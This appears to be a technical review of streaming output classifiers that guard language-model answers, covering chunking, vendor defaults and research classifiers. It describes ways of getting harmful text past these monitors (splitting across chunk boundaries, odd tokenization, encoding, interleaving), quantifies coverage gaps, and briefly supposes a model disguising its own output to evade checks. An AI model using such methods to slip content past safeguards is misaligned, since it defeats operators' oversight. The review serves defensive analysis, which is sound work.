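# How well streaming output classifiers withstand split, encoded and disguised text

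## How an answer is checked while it is being written

A streaming output classifier is a program that reads a language model's answer as the model writes it, estimates whether the answer is harmful, and can cut it off. AI companies run these classifiers beside their models as a second safeguard, in case the model fails to refuse. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that programmers who use its Claude models can tell which safeguard acted, because the classifier ends the answer with a special code, while the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text.

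Someone who wants a harmful answer has a reason to make the model write it in a form the classifier will not recognise. In principle, a model could also use such a form unprompted. How well the classifier works against such text depends a good deal on choices that have little to do with attackers, such as how much text it reads before each decision and whether the user has already received that text.

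### Tokens, streaming and scores

Language models read and write text in tokens, units that are often only part of a word. The model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and uses the result to produce the next. A service can send the whole answer once it is finished, which is the default in OpenAI's programming interface, or it can stream the answer, sending each piece while the model is still writing the rest. In a sample from OpenAI's developer documentation, a short joke reaches the user's program in twelve fragments, most of them a single word. Streaming shortens the wait for the first words but barely changes how fast the model writes. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, a post about its guardrail software, describes that wait as critical to how fast a service feels.

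An output classifier takes the part of the answer written so far, the prefix, and returns a score. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, a technical report on an openly available classifier, treat the score as a probability. In slightly simplified notation it is

p_t = P(unsafe | x, r_1, …, r_t),

where x is the user's prompt and r_1 to r_t are the first t tokens of the answer. The operator then picks a threshold, and the simplest rule stops the answer the first time p_t reaches it. A low threshold catches more harm but also stops more harmless answers. Those mistaken stops are false positives, and the harmful answers that get through are false negatives.

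The harmless answers most likely to be blocked by mistake share their vocabulary with harmful ones. Lenin and colleagues mention a security engineer who asks how a type of exploit works in order to patch it, and a nurse who asks about overdose thresholds. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns developers that legitimate cybersecurity and life-science work can trigger its models' classifiers. So an operator cannot simply lower the threshold until nothing harmful passes, because that would block answers that customers need for their work.

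### Text already sent cannot be recalled

A classifier is usually more accurate when it has more text. The opening words of an answer about making a chemical compound could lead into a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure, and Lenin and colleagues point out that the prefix alone may not be enough to tell which. Even a simple search for fixed words can be wrong about a prefix. In *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, Frost (2026) gives the example of a filter for the whole word "cat" that finds a match at the end of a prefix, but the next letter turns the word into "cats".

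Waiting also has a drawback, because nobody can take back text that has reached the user. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial answer when a classifier steps in midway, but this depends on the receiving software, which a user who wanted the text may well control. Lenin and colleagues therefore count two errors that exist only in streaming. One is stopping an answer because of its prefix when the full answer would have been harmless. The other is stopping a harmful answer after the user has seen the harmful part.

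Some researchers also disagree about what a score on an unfinished answer should mean. Many classifiers try to detect the point at which the answer has become harmful. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead proposes scoring an unfinished answer by how harmful its likely continuations would be. This allows the classifier to stop the answer earlier, but the decision then depends on a prediction about text that the model has not yet written.

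Checking the full answer once gives the classifier the most context. If the service holds the answer back until the check is complete, the user sees no unchecked text but loses the benefit of streaming. According to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, the documentation of a guardrail library, the library does this by default and offers streaming as a faster but riskier setting, in which violating text may briefly appear before a check catches it. OpenAI also has an intermediate approach for its own service. When it suspects a user of breaking its policies, it may delay the stream, run additional checks, and send nothing if the answer fails them.

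At the other extreme, the classifier produces a new score at every token, which gives it the earliest possible chance to act. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *SentGuard* that a few tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions, and that calling a classifier so often is wasteful. The objection about instability is harder to dismiss than the one about waste, which has less force against classifiers that are built for the job and carry their work forward from token to token. Lenin and colleagues found that theirs took 0.37 milliseconds per token on one data-centre chip checking 64 answers at once.

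Checking in chunks, or blocks of consecutive tokens, lies between the two. Yu and colleagues use sentences as chunks. Their system holds back the newest sentence, checks the answer up to and including that sentence, and releases it only if the check passes. Meanwhile, the model writes the next sentence. They estimated the delay by replaying answers of 160 tokens in 16 chunks on average, with 36 milliseconds for each check. Pausing the model at every check added 576 milliseconds in total, while letting it write during the checks added only 36 milliseconds at writing speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. Holding back one sentence therefore adds little delay, at least with a classifier that small.

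How often a classifier checks text does not determine whether the text is held back until the check finishes. NVIDIA's software, for example, can check in chunks while sending each token to the user immediately, and the company says that objectionable text may already have been sent by the time a check fails. This approach limits how much harmful text a user receives, but the first piece can still get through.

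### Why repeated checks are hard to tune

A streaming classifier gets many opportunities to be wrong about the same harmless answer. Suppose that it makes 50 checks, that each wrongly flags the answer with probability 0.001, and that the checks are independent of each other. The answer survives only if it passes all 50, so the chance that the service stops it is

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.049,

or about 4.9%. An error rate of one in a thousand per check has become roughly one in twenty per answer. To get back to one in a thousand per answer, the operator would need a per-check rate of about one in 50,000, which generally means a higher threshold and more missed harm.

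In practice, the checks on one answer are correlated because each prefix contains the one before it. If all 50 checks agreed, the rate per answer would be 0.1%. The rate cannot exceed 50 × 0.1%, or 5%, whatever the correlation, so assuming independence gives close to the worst case. An operator who estimates the rate per answer from the per-check rate alone could be off by a factor of nearly 50, and so has to measure it on whole answers.

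Yu and colleagues measured how often several existing classifiers flagged at least one prefix (the text written so far) of a safe answer, using five test sets. On the set they built themselves, which includes the model's written reasoning as well as its final answer, WildGuard flagged 45% of the safe answers at some point and Llama Guard 3 flagged 59%. Both classifiers are meant for complete answers, and they did well on complete answers from the same set, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed harm and false alarms, with a maximum of 100) of 95.4 and 91.8. The rates of flagged safe answers were much lower on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, at about 6% for WildGuard and 15% for Llama Guard 3.

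In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) took a 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on complete answers and ran it on the partial answer after every token. Compared with a single check at the end, this raised the share of harmful answers caught from 92.3% to 98.4%, but it also raised the share of harmless answers wrongly flagged from 6.7% to 36.8%. Each extra check gives the classifier another chance to flag an answer, whether or not the answer is harmful.

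A common way to reduce false alarms is to require more than one flagged token before stopping an answer. When Li and colleagues raised the required number in tests of their own classifier, the share of stopped answers that were actually harmful rose from about 84% to about 98%, but the share of harmful answers that were stopped fell from about 99% to 91%. Lenin and colleagues warn against requiring too many high scores in a row. A single threshold fires on isolated spikes in the score, but a rule that needs a long run of high scores can never fire on a harmful answer shorter than that run. Average results on most test sets will not reveal this problem because the sets contain few such short answers.

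An evader's harmful answer can therefore look somewhat suspicious and still get through, as long as it scores below a threshold that the operator has already raised for the sake of ordinary users. Under some rules, it may even exceed that threshold for a token or two.

### Four ways of arranging an answer

A jailbreak is a way of using a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks get the model to answer questions it would otherwise refuse. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts the known techniques into seven families, including role play, persuasion and false claims of authority. Encoding and obfuscation together form another of the seven. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful questions in a field, which makes it more serious because whoever finds one can reuse it from question to question.

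Developers look for these weaknesses through red-teaming, which means making authorised attempts to defeat a system's safeguards. Increasingly, they and outside testers report how much effort or money an attack takes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably, and reports that this cost varies more than a hundredfold across four leading models. The British government's AI Security Institute has seen large improvements in the best-protected models but, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

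A model that has agreed to answer may still have an output classifier to get past. Four classes of arrangement bear on that.

*Boundary splitting* spreads harmful content across two consecutive checks, so that neither covers enough of it to reach the threshold. A system's vulnerability to this depends on how much earlier text each check includes.

*Tokenization effects* come from the way software divides text into tokens. A small change in spelling or spacing, which a human reader may hardly notice, can turn a familiar word into a sequence of tokens that rarely appeared in the classifier's training data.

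*Encoding* means writing the content in a code that the recipient can convert back. A classifier that cannot decode the text cannot detect that its content is harmful.

*Interleaving* mixes harmful content with harmless text, so the harmful part is a small share of what the classifier scores. The recipient ignores the harmless text.

In each case the classifier scores the characters or tokens in the portions it receives, but the recipient joins the pieces, reads past the odd spelling, decodes the text or skips the padding, and ends up with a different text that nobody has checked. This differs from misjudging text that the recipient reads exactly as written, and more training on plainly worded harm may not fix it. Interleaving fits this description least well, because the classifier may have every harmful word available and give those words too little weight.

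Boundary splitting has the cleanest remedy of any class, but only for filters that search for fixed patterns. Frost's filter keeps its progress on every unfinished match from one chunk to the next, and withholds the chunk that completes a match. He proves that it makes the same decisions as a filter that rescans the whole prefix each time, however the text is divided. Repeating a fixed amount of earlier text in each check cannot give this guarantee, because some patterns can span more text than any fixed overlap. Frost makes no claim about meaning, and the guarantee does not cover paraphrase or look-alike characters.

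### The same gap in network security

Network engineers faced this problem long before language models. An intrusion detection system monitors the traffic entering an organisation's network and raises an alarm when it recognises an attack. *Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) describes how a skilled attacker can evade such a system by exploiting ambiguities in the traffic, so that the monitor and the computer it protects reconstruct different messages from the same packets.

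Some of the ambiguity came from poor engineering. Internet traffic often travels in fragments, and in a 1998 test that Handley and colleagues cite, none of the four commercial systems reassembled the fragments correctly. This was an earlier form of boundary splitting, and a more careful monitor can handle it. The harder problem was that different computers interpret irregular traffic differently. Unless a monitor can identify the receiving computer, it cannot determine which message that computer will reconstruct, however thorough its analysis.

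They proposed a traffic normaliser, a device in the path of the traffic that rewrites anything ambiguous before either the monitor or the destination receives it. Normalisation, converting material to a standard form before checking it, is also an obvious defence for text. In the network version, the device needs memory and can itself be attacked. Some rewriting also interferes with legitimate uses. For example, one correction they considered would break a standard tool for diagnosing network faults. They also considered having the monitor follow every possible reading in parallel, which works when there are few readings but becomes unmanageable when each new packet can add another.

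The network normaliser changed what the destination received, so the monitor and the destination had to interpret it the same way. By contrast, a service that normalises only the classifier's copy of an answer leaves the user's copy unchanged. This avoids garbling harmless code, names and foreign words, but it also lets the user read the original in a way that the normalisation did not anticipate.

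### Who asks for the arrangement

Handley and colleagues also warn that if the computers at both ends are compromised, a monitor or normaliser can do little to stop them from using encryption or some other hidden channel. How far this applies to language models depends largely on who the two ends are.

Usually the user asks for the arrangement. The user wants the harmful content, knows how to recover it, and gets the model to go along. Sender and recipient are cooperating, as in the network case, but they have normally had to agree on the arrangement in the conversation itself, where the operator can read it. An answer that looks harmless alone may look very different beside the request that produced it. Anthropic later found that red-teamers relied on this difference in what it calls reconstruction, where harmless-looking parts are put together afterwards, and output obfuscation, where the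 answer is worded or encoded to look innocent. Reading the conversation does not fully solve the problem because, as Giarrusso and colleagues note, a user can spread the intent over several turns that each look benign.

If a model chose to disguise its output, the conversation would contain no instruction for a classifier to find. The classifier would have only the answer to work from, unless the operator also examined the model's written reasoning or its internal activations. But the model would have to devise the disguise itself, and it would need a recipient able to read it, perhaps another copy of the model or a program acting on the text, because an unsuspecting user would see only the harmless version. Frost's guarantee for fixed patterns holds whether the user or the model is responsible for the disguise, since he lets the adversary influence the model as well as the prompt, but encoded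 text is unlikely to contain those patterns in either case.

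## Guardrail products that check answers in chunks

Companies that build chatbots can use existing software to check streamed output. NVIDIA offers NeMo Guardrails, an open-source program that sits between a language model and its user. The operator chooses the checks, which NVIDIA calls rails, such as a classifier for harmful content or a detector of personal data. The program controls how much text each check receives and when the text reaches the user. Microsoft and Amazon build similar filters into their cloud services for language models.

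### How NeMo Guardrails handles a stream

NeMo Guardrails checks complete answers unless the operator switches streaming on. With streaming on, it collects tokens into chunks of 200, the default size in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, and checks each chunk with the last 50 tokens of the previous one as context. The first check therefore covers tokens 1 to 200, the second 151 to 400, and the third 351 to 600. The user receives each token only once. If the answer ends partway through a chunk, the program processes the remaining tokens, according to NVIDIA's reference page *nemoguardrails.rails.llm.buffer*.

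The checks can also take the user's request into account. NVIDIA's *KV Cache Reuse for NemoGuard NIM* describes the company's content-safety classifier, a language model that receives fixed instructions followed by the user's question and the answer. In *feat(iorails): IORails support for streaming output rails*, project developer tgasser-nv (2026) wrote a version of the streaming code that gives each check the conversation's messages, the new chunk and the overlap. Under the default settings, the classifier therefore receives the question and 250 tokens of the answer at the seventh chunk, but not the answer's first 1,150 tokens. By contrast, an exchange classifier of the kind Anthropic later adopted reads the conversation and the whole answer so far.

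The "stream_first" setting determines whether the user gets each chunk before or after the program checks it. It is on by default, so the user gets the chunk first. If the check then fails, the program sends an error message and ends the stream, but the user already has the text. NVIDIA leaves the receiving application to handle that. With the setting off, the program checks each chunk before sending it, so a chunk that fails never reaches the user, but every chunk is delayed by the time its check takes.

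NVIDIA's descriptions of the default differ slightly. In one, the program sends each token as the chunk fills, and in the other it sends the whole chunk once it is full. Either way, the user can receive 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, before they are checked. In tgasser-nv's code, the program waits for the result on one chunk before sending the next, so a slow classifier does not let more unchecked text out.

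NVIDIA also suggests two alternative configurations. The low-latency one uses 50-token chunks with 20 tokens of context and sends text to the user before checking it. The maximum-safety one uses 300-token chunks with 75 tokens of context and checks text before sending it.

### What the overlap covers

NVIDIA says the carried-over tokens ensure that a check can evaluate a complete sentence even when the sentence spans two chunks. That holds for any passage of up to 51 tokens, which covers most sentences. In the worst case, only the last token falls in the new chunk, and the 50 tokens of context supply the rest. Whether a single check contains all of a longer passage depends on where the passage falls. If a 100-token passage falls at random in a long answer, the chance that no check contains all of it is 49 in 200, or about 25%.

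This helps explain the trade-off NVIDIA describes between chunk sizes. It says that chunks of 200 to 256 tokens give better context to checks such as those for invented facts, while chunks of 128 tokens reduce delay but risk missing violations that span two chunks. NVIDIA gives no detection rates for either size. With a 50-token overlap, the same 100-token passage would be split across checks about 38% of the time with 128-token chunks and 19% of the time with 256-token chunks. Larger chunks make splits rarer, but the longest passage that always fits within one check stays at 51 tokens unless the operator increases the overlap.

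A classifier may well recognise harm from part of a passage, so these percentages are not miss rates. They also depend on passages falling at random, which is a reasonable assumption for ordinary answers but not for an answer that someone has arranged to avoid detection.

### What Azure and Bedrock promise

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and Amazon Bedrock, from Amazon's cloud company AWS, each offer two streaming modes. In the mode both companies call asynchronous, the filter runs in the background while text goes to the user. The table draws on Microsoft's *Content streaming* and AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, and includes NeMo Guardrails for comparison.

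| Product and mode | When the user receives text | What the vendor says about text shown before a block |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails, default | Before its check | The user has already received the chunk that fails |
| NeMo Guardrails, check first | After its check | The user never receives the chunk that fails |
| Azure, default | After its check | The filter fully vets text before release |
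| Azure, asynchronous | Immediately | A block signal comes within about 1,000 characters of the violating text |
| Bedrock, synchronous (default) | After its check | The filter scans every chunk before release |
| Bedrock, asynchronous | Immediately | Inappropriate text may appear until the scan finishes, with no stated limit |

By default, Microsoft's and AWS's products check text before sending it to users, while NVIDIA's sends it before checking. An operator who switches from Microsoft or AWS to NVIDIA and keeps the defaults could therefore start showing users unchecked text without having decided to.

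The guarantees in the table apply only to harm that the filter recognises. "Fully vetted" means the filter has examined the text and let it through, so a disguised passage that scores low also counts as fully vetted. The 1,000-character window has the same limitation, because the filter sends no signal about a passage it never flags.

In Microsoft's example of an asynchronous block, a user asks for the lyrics of a song. The block's annotation covers about 990 characters of the answer, all of which had already been sent. Microsoft recommends that applications using this mode remove flagged text from the screen. Like Anthropic's advice to discard partial answers, removing the text does not stop a user who wants to keep it. In October 2024, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the mode was a preview for customers with special approval. It is now open to all customers.

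The same 2024 document says that if the filter was down or could not finish in time, the request went through unfiltered and the response included an error message to indicate this. Microsoft's example was a non-streamed answer, but it advised customers to check for the error in general.

### How much earlier text the cloud filters read

Of the three vendors, only NVIDIA states how much earlier text it includes in each check. Microsoft doesn't state its buffer size or how much text it carries over between checks. In its sample of an asynchronous stream that passes the filter, two successive annotations both start at the beginning of the answer, which is consistent with a filter that rereads the whole answer each time. But the sample answer is only about 530 characters long, so it is weak evidence of how the filter behaves 5,000 characters into an answer.

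AWS gives a chunk size but no overlap between chunks. According to *StreamingConfigurations*, which covers Bedrock's agent product, the filter runs every 50 characters by default. That is about eight words, far too little to judge most answers if the check includes no other text. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* gives the same default and advises programmers to raise it to 1,000 characters for reasons of cost and capacity. This cuts the checks on a 5,000-character piece of code from 100 to 5. The change may also improve detection by giving each check more text, though AWS doesn't claim this. In synchronous mode, it also makes the text arrive in larger pieces.

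Developers can also split the stream themselves and send each piece to Bedrock's filter. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API with long-context inputs and streaming outputs* (2024) warns that a critical piece of text could span two or more chunks. It advises developers to keep sentences whole, an idea some research systems build on, and to carry over any context the next check needs. For simplicity, the post's sample code instead cuts by character count and empties its buffer after every check, so each piece reaches the filter without any earlier text.

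The later post on code generation has a similar gap. AWS recommends checking finished code thoroughly before saving it, and one of its samples sends the complete code in a single request. But its sample for saving files splits each file into 1,000-character pieces with no overlap, so a developer who copied it would check the file in fragments even though the whole file was available.

### Meaning that builds up over a long answer

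No fixed overlap between chunks reliably catches harm that depends on widely separated parts of an answer. Suppose an answer about a private person gives her name in the first chunk, her street in the fourth and the hours when her house is empty in the eighth. Each detail could appear in a harmless answer. The three together are dangerous, but no 250-token check includes more than one. The user's question may reveal the purpose, but only if the user stated it plainly.

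Long answers spread their meaning across passages even when nobody is trying to evade a classifier. A writer names a substance once and calls it "the mixture" for the next page, or gives a quantity early and later says to use the same amount. A classifier that receives only the later passage does not have the text that identifies the mixture.

Missing context also causes false positives. An answer might introduce a fraudulent email as an example to point out the warning signs. A check several hundred tokens later could include the email but not the introduction. The user's question would help here too, which is a good reason for NVIDIA's code to include the conversation.

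When the program rereads the whole answer so far at every check, the first check after the model writes the last of the three details about the woman covers all of them, however far apart they are. Rereading works best when the program also checks each chunk before releasing it. The name and street have already gone out by then, but the program can still withhold the chunk with the hours. If it releases chunks before checking them, the user gets the hours too.

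Rereading helps most against boundary splitting. It does much less against encoding and interleaving, which can defeat a classifier that has the complete text.

Checking more than a single answer can also block harmless requests. AWS's *Build safe generative AI applications like a Pro* gives the example of a shop whose filter blocks talk of bananas. If each check covers the full conversation, a customer who has asked about bananas once cannot then book a flight, because the banned word is still in the history. AWS therefore advises checking only the latest user message or a few recent turns, though it acknowledges that some attacks span several turns. The problem arises partly because the filter treats old text as new. A classifier could use the history as context and judge only the latest message, which would let the customer book the flight.

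### What rereading costs

Take a 2,000-token answer in ten chunks of 200. If the classifier starts afresh each time and rereads the whole prefix, it processes 200 tokens at the first check, 400 at the second, and so on up to 2,000 at the tenth:

200 + 400 + … + 2,000 = 200 × 55 = 11,000 tokens.

If each check rereads the whole answer so far, a classifier reads n(n + c)/(2c) tokens in total for an answer of n tokens split evenly into chunks of c tokens. This total grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. With 200-token chunks, it is 11,000 tokens for a 2,000-token answer and 42,000 for a 4,000-token answer. NVIDIA's default carries over only 50 tokens between checks, so the 2,000-token answer takes 2,450 tokens of reading, with 200 in the first check and 250 in each of the other nine.

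Caching can avoid most of the rereading. A typical language model computes internal values for each token that depend only on that token and the ones before it. These values stay the same as the answer grows, so the classifier can store them and process only the new chunk. With caching, it processes about 2,000 tokens in total, slightly fewer than NVIDIA's overlap requires without caching, and still takes the whole prefix into account at every check.

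Caching requires the operator to keep the stored values in memory for every answer in progress. Each new token still involves a calculation over all the earlier ones, so the work per chunk rises somewhat as the answer gets longer. At each check, the classifier also has to reprocess any instructions that come after the answer in its input.

NVIDIA already supports caching for its content-safety classifier, but describes using it for the instructions at the start of the input, which are about 370 tokens long and never change. Without caching, ten checks would process those instructions ten times, adding 3,700 tokens. The total would then be 14,700 tokens for rereading the prefix and 6,150 for NVIDIA's overlap, so the more thorough method would process about 2.4 times as many tokens, rather than 4.5 times. HaloGuard 2.0 already reuses its earlier work as it moves through the answer, too.

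AWS charges for guardrail checks by the amount of text in each request, in units of 1,000 characters per safeguard. Checking an 8,000-character answer (about 2,000 tokens) in separate 1,000-character pieces uses eight units per safeguard, while resending all the earlier text with each new piece uses 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36. Even if AWS cached the earlier text internally, the customer would still pay for it each time it was resent. This may be why developers settle for less context than the technology allows.

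### No published tests of deliberate splitting

None of these NVIDIA, Microsoft and AWS documents reports a test in which someone split harmful content to get it past the filter. They are good evidence of how the products work, but not of how well they resist attempts to evade them.

The streaming figures NVIDIA publishes measure speed. *Working with Streaming Output* reports a test of 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o with and without streaming. Streaming cut the average wait for the first token from 3.68 to 0.55, presumably in seconds. NVIDIA ran the test with its default settings, which send text before checking it, so the result does not show how long users would wait if the checks came first. The automated tests for tgasser-nv's code use stand-ins for both the model and the checks, so they can show that the program stops the stream when a check fails, but not that a real classifier would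 have flagged the text.

AWS advises customers to test their own configurations, including on unusual cases, and offers a mode that records what the filter would have done to live traffic without blocking anything. This mode is a sensible way to find false positives but is less useful for finding missed harm, since ordinary traffic contains few attempts at evasion and the filter does not log the harm it misses. An operator could learn more by taking answers known to be harmful and counting how many the classifier flags when it reads them whole but misses when the product splits them into chunks. Any of the three vendors could publish that number for its default settings.

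## Classifiers trained to judge unfinished answers

Most classifiers for harmful text are trained on complete answers, but in a stream nearly every text they receive is a fragment. Li and colleagues describe this as a gap between training and use, and built a classifier called the Streaming Content Monitor to close it. Qwen3Guard-Stream (2025), StreamGuard (April 2026) and SentGuard (June 2026) address the same gap. They differ mainly in how their developers label unfinished answers for training, and those labels largely determine when each classifier stops an answer.

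### Too many alarms, or alarms that come too late

Li and colleagues measured the gap by training language models of three sizes to classify complete answers, then running each model in two ways. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers, out of 100.

| Size of the classifier (parameters) | Trained on full answers, one check at the end | Trained on full answers, checked at every token | Streaming Content Monitor |
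|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

The loss grows with model size, from 7 points to 14, and comes mainly from false positives. At 1.5 billion parameters, the share of harmless answers flagged rose from about 2% to 21%.

Two details make the monitor look somewhat better than it is. Li and colleagues let each classifier wait for up to ten high-scoring tokens before stopping an answer, and chose the number that worked best. The two larger classifiers trained on full answers did best at the maximum of ten, so a longer wait might have narrowed the gap. The largest one also did worse than the smaller two even on complete answers, so it is a weak baseline. The middle row is probably the fairest comparison, and there the monitor roughly matches a check of the full answer but does not beat it.

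Yu and colleagues found that training a classifier only on complete answers can also make it too slow. They trained one version of SentGuard on complete answers and another on a mixture of complete and unfinished ones. On WildGuardTest, a public test set, the first version caught 61% of harmful answers within the first two sentences, while the second caught 89%. When the first version did catch a harmful answer, it took 8.9 sentences on average, compared with 2.6 for the second. Yu and colleagues argue that the improvement is more than a shift in threshold because it persists later in the answer. That argument is weak, since a lower threshold would also raise detection at every point, and they do not compare the two versions' false positives.

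Giving every prefix the same label as the finished answer would be the simplest remedy, but *Predict, Don't React*, the paper that introduced StreamGuard, argues that this marks openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever a harmful answer starts with them. In support of this, Li and colleagues found that their monitor raised frequent false alarms when trained only on whole-answer labels. Anthropic later addressed a similar problem in the loss function of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations. The four systems here instead use finer labels, which are expensive if people have to write them.

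### Labelling words: the Streaming Content Monitor

Li and colleagues produced their labels mostly by machine. Their dataset, FineHarm, contains about 29,000 prompt-answer pairs, with 12,837 harmful answers and 16,245 harmless ones. Many of the answers came from an existing dataset. An uncensored model wrote the rest, and three moderation tools voted on whether each of those was harmful. Another language model then split the answers into sentences and marked the harmful sentences. Software labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful, but not function words such as "of" and "the".

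The word labels are therefore sentence labels with the small words removed. Li and colleagues also tried two subtler methods. One compared how likely a safety-trained model and an uncensored model were to write each word, and the other asked a model to make an answer harmless by deleting as few words as possible. A monitor trained on the cruder sentence-based labels scored 97.9, compared with 89.9 and 92.8 for the alternatives. This comparison shows which labels work best for sorting whole answers, but not which words make an answer harmful.

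They kept a harmful answer only if at least one of its sentences was marked harmful, and a harmless answer only if none was. This cut the number of harmless answers from 29,564 to 16,245. The discarded answers probably include many harmless ones with a suspicious-looking sentence, the kind a streaming classifier is likely to stop by mistake. The test set is a tenth of the filtered data, so the monitor would probably raise more false alarms in ordinary use than it did in the test.

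In training, the monitor learns from the token labels and the answer's overall label together. It minimises

L = α·L_token + (1 − α)·L_answer + β·L_logic,

where α and β set the weight of each part. L_token measures how far the token scores are from their labels. L_answer does the same for a score of the whole answer, which a separate scorer produces at the last token. The final term penalises disagreement between the two:

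L_logic = −log(1 − a + a·m),

where a is the score of the whole answer and m is the highest token score. If a is 0.9 and m only 0.2, the penalty is −log 0.28, or about 1.27. If m rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.09. The term therefore pushes at least one token score up when the answer as a whole looks harmful. It has no effect when a is zero, so on harmless answers the token labels have to keep the scores down. Removing the term cost the 1.5-billion-parameter monitor more than five points, but cost the other two sizes only about one.

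After training, Li and colleagues discard the whole-answer scorer and use only the token scores. The largest monitor caught 97.2% of the harmful answers in the FineHarm test set and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones. It stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average, and about half of them within the first 10%. Harmful answers in FineHarm average 416 words, so the user would typically have received about 75 words by the time the monitor stopped the answer, unless the service holds text back. Li and colleagues do not report how many milliseconds a check takes, or how the monitor performs on anyone else's test set.

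### Finding where the harm begins: Qwen3Guard-Stream

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes Qwen3Guard, a family of openly available classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team. Alibaba Cloud says the same technology powers its commercial moderation service. Qwen3Guard-Gen reads a complete answer and writes a verdict, while Qwen3Guard-Stream scores each token as it arrives. Both come in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

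The streaming version is a Qwen3 language model with two small classifiers, called heads, attached to its last layer. One judges the user's prompt once it is complete, and the other judges every token of the answer. Each head produces probabilities for three labels (safe, controversial and unsafe) and identifies the type of harm. "Controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on context or an operator's policy. Strict mode treats such content as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe.

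To label the training data, Zhao and colleagues looked for the token at which each harmful answer first became harmful. Several language models continued the answer from each prefix, and Qwen3Guard-Gen classified the continuations. A prefix became a candidate if at least 85% of its continuations were unsafe or controversial. This test alone can flag prefixes too early, since some models produce harmful text from a harmless opening. A much larger Qwen model therefore also judged each candidate prefix, with instructions not to guess what came next. The last token of the first prefix to pass both tests became the boundary. Every token before it was labeled "safe", and the boundary token and everything after it received the label of the full answer.

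Zhao and colleagues report that streaming lowers F1 by around two points compared with Qwen3Guard-Gen. For the 8-billion-parameter models, the average over seven English sets of answers fell from 83.9 to 81.1, and the Chinese average from 87.1 to 85.0. Across all three sizes and the English, Chinese and multilingual tests of answers, the loss ranged from 1.8 to 3.6 points and averaged about 2.6. These averages use whichever of strict and loose mode did better on each test set, but an operator has to choose a mode in advance. *Predict, Don't React* reports a 3.2-point difference between the 8-billion-parameter models over six English sets, with strict mode used throughout. That is still modest compared with the losses in Li and colleagues' experiment.

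The published scores also depend on a rule that flags an answer only when two tokens in a row are labelled unsafe or controversial. Software built around the classifier may not follow this rule. Mozilla.ai's *Qwen3Guard-Stream*, the documentation of one such package, describes a function that feeds in a finished answer token by token and reports the worst label any token received. A single wrongly labelled token can therefore get an answer flagged, so a developer using this function should expect more false positives than Zhao and colleagues' figures suggest.

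To test timing, people marked the sentence in which each of 813 unsafe answers first became unsafe or controversial. In 86% of cases, the first token the classifier flagged was in that sentence. However, *Predict, Don't React*, which reuses the same answers, reports that the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of them. Since every answer in the set is unsafe, a useless classifier that stopped all answers in their first sentence would score 91%. The 86% figure is informative only alongside a false-positive rate from harmless answers.

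A harder set contained 569 answers that included the model's written reasoning, which tends to be long and informal. On this set, the classifier detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

### Guarding a model with a different tokenizer

A tokenizer divides text into tokens, and different families of models use different tokenizers. According to its model card, Qwen's streaming classifier needs Qwen3 tokens, so it works best alongside models that share Qwen3's tokenizer. To guard any other model, the operator has to turn the answer back into text, divide it into Qwen3 tokens, and feed these to the classifier as they arrive.

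This is easy for finished text but harder for a stream, because the right way to divide the latest characters into tokens can depend on characters the guarded model has not yet written. Suppose the model writes "break" and then "fast". Qwen3's tokenizer may have a single token for "breakfast", but the classifier has already processed "break". The operator can wait for each word to finish, which adds a little delay, or reprocess the last word, which adds computation. Passing on the pieces as they arrive avoids both, but gives the classifier divisions that were rare in its training data. Zhao and colleagues tested accuracy on finished answers, which software can convert all at once, so their results do not show how much these divisions affect accuracy.

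A single character can also take more than one token, so a prefix may end partway through a character. When *Predict, Don't React* compared classifiers with different tokenizers, it skipped any prefix that did not form valid text.

Conversion may also help when the guarded model produces a familiar word through an unusual sequence of tokens, because converting the word from text restores the usual sequence. A classifier that takes the guarded model's own tokens would receive the unusual sequence. Conversion does not help when a word's letters or spacing have changed.

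### Forecasting harm: StreamGuard

StreamGuard, from the company SB Intuitions, estimates how harmful an answer is likely to become. In the notation used earlier, where x is the prompt and r_1 to r_t are the tokens so far, its target is

V(x, r_1, …, r_t) = E[h(x, completed answer)],

where h is a harm score between 0 and 1 and the average E is over likely ways of completing the answer. An answer that has announced instructions for building a weapon but not yet given any could already have a high value.

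Nobody can compute this average exactly, so StreamGuard's developers sampled 16 continuations for each prefix they labelled, four from each of four Llama and Qwen models. Qwen3Guard scored the completed answers, and the mean score became the training target. For example, if it scored 12 of the 16 answers as 1 and the rest as 0, the target would be 0.75. Qwen3Guard-Stream's labels also start from sampled continuations but, unlike StreamGuard's, require a second judgement that the prefix is already harmful.

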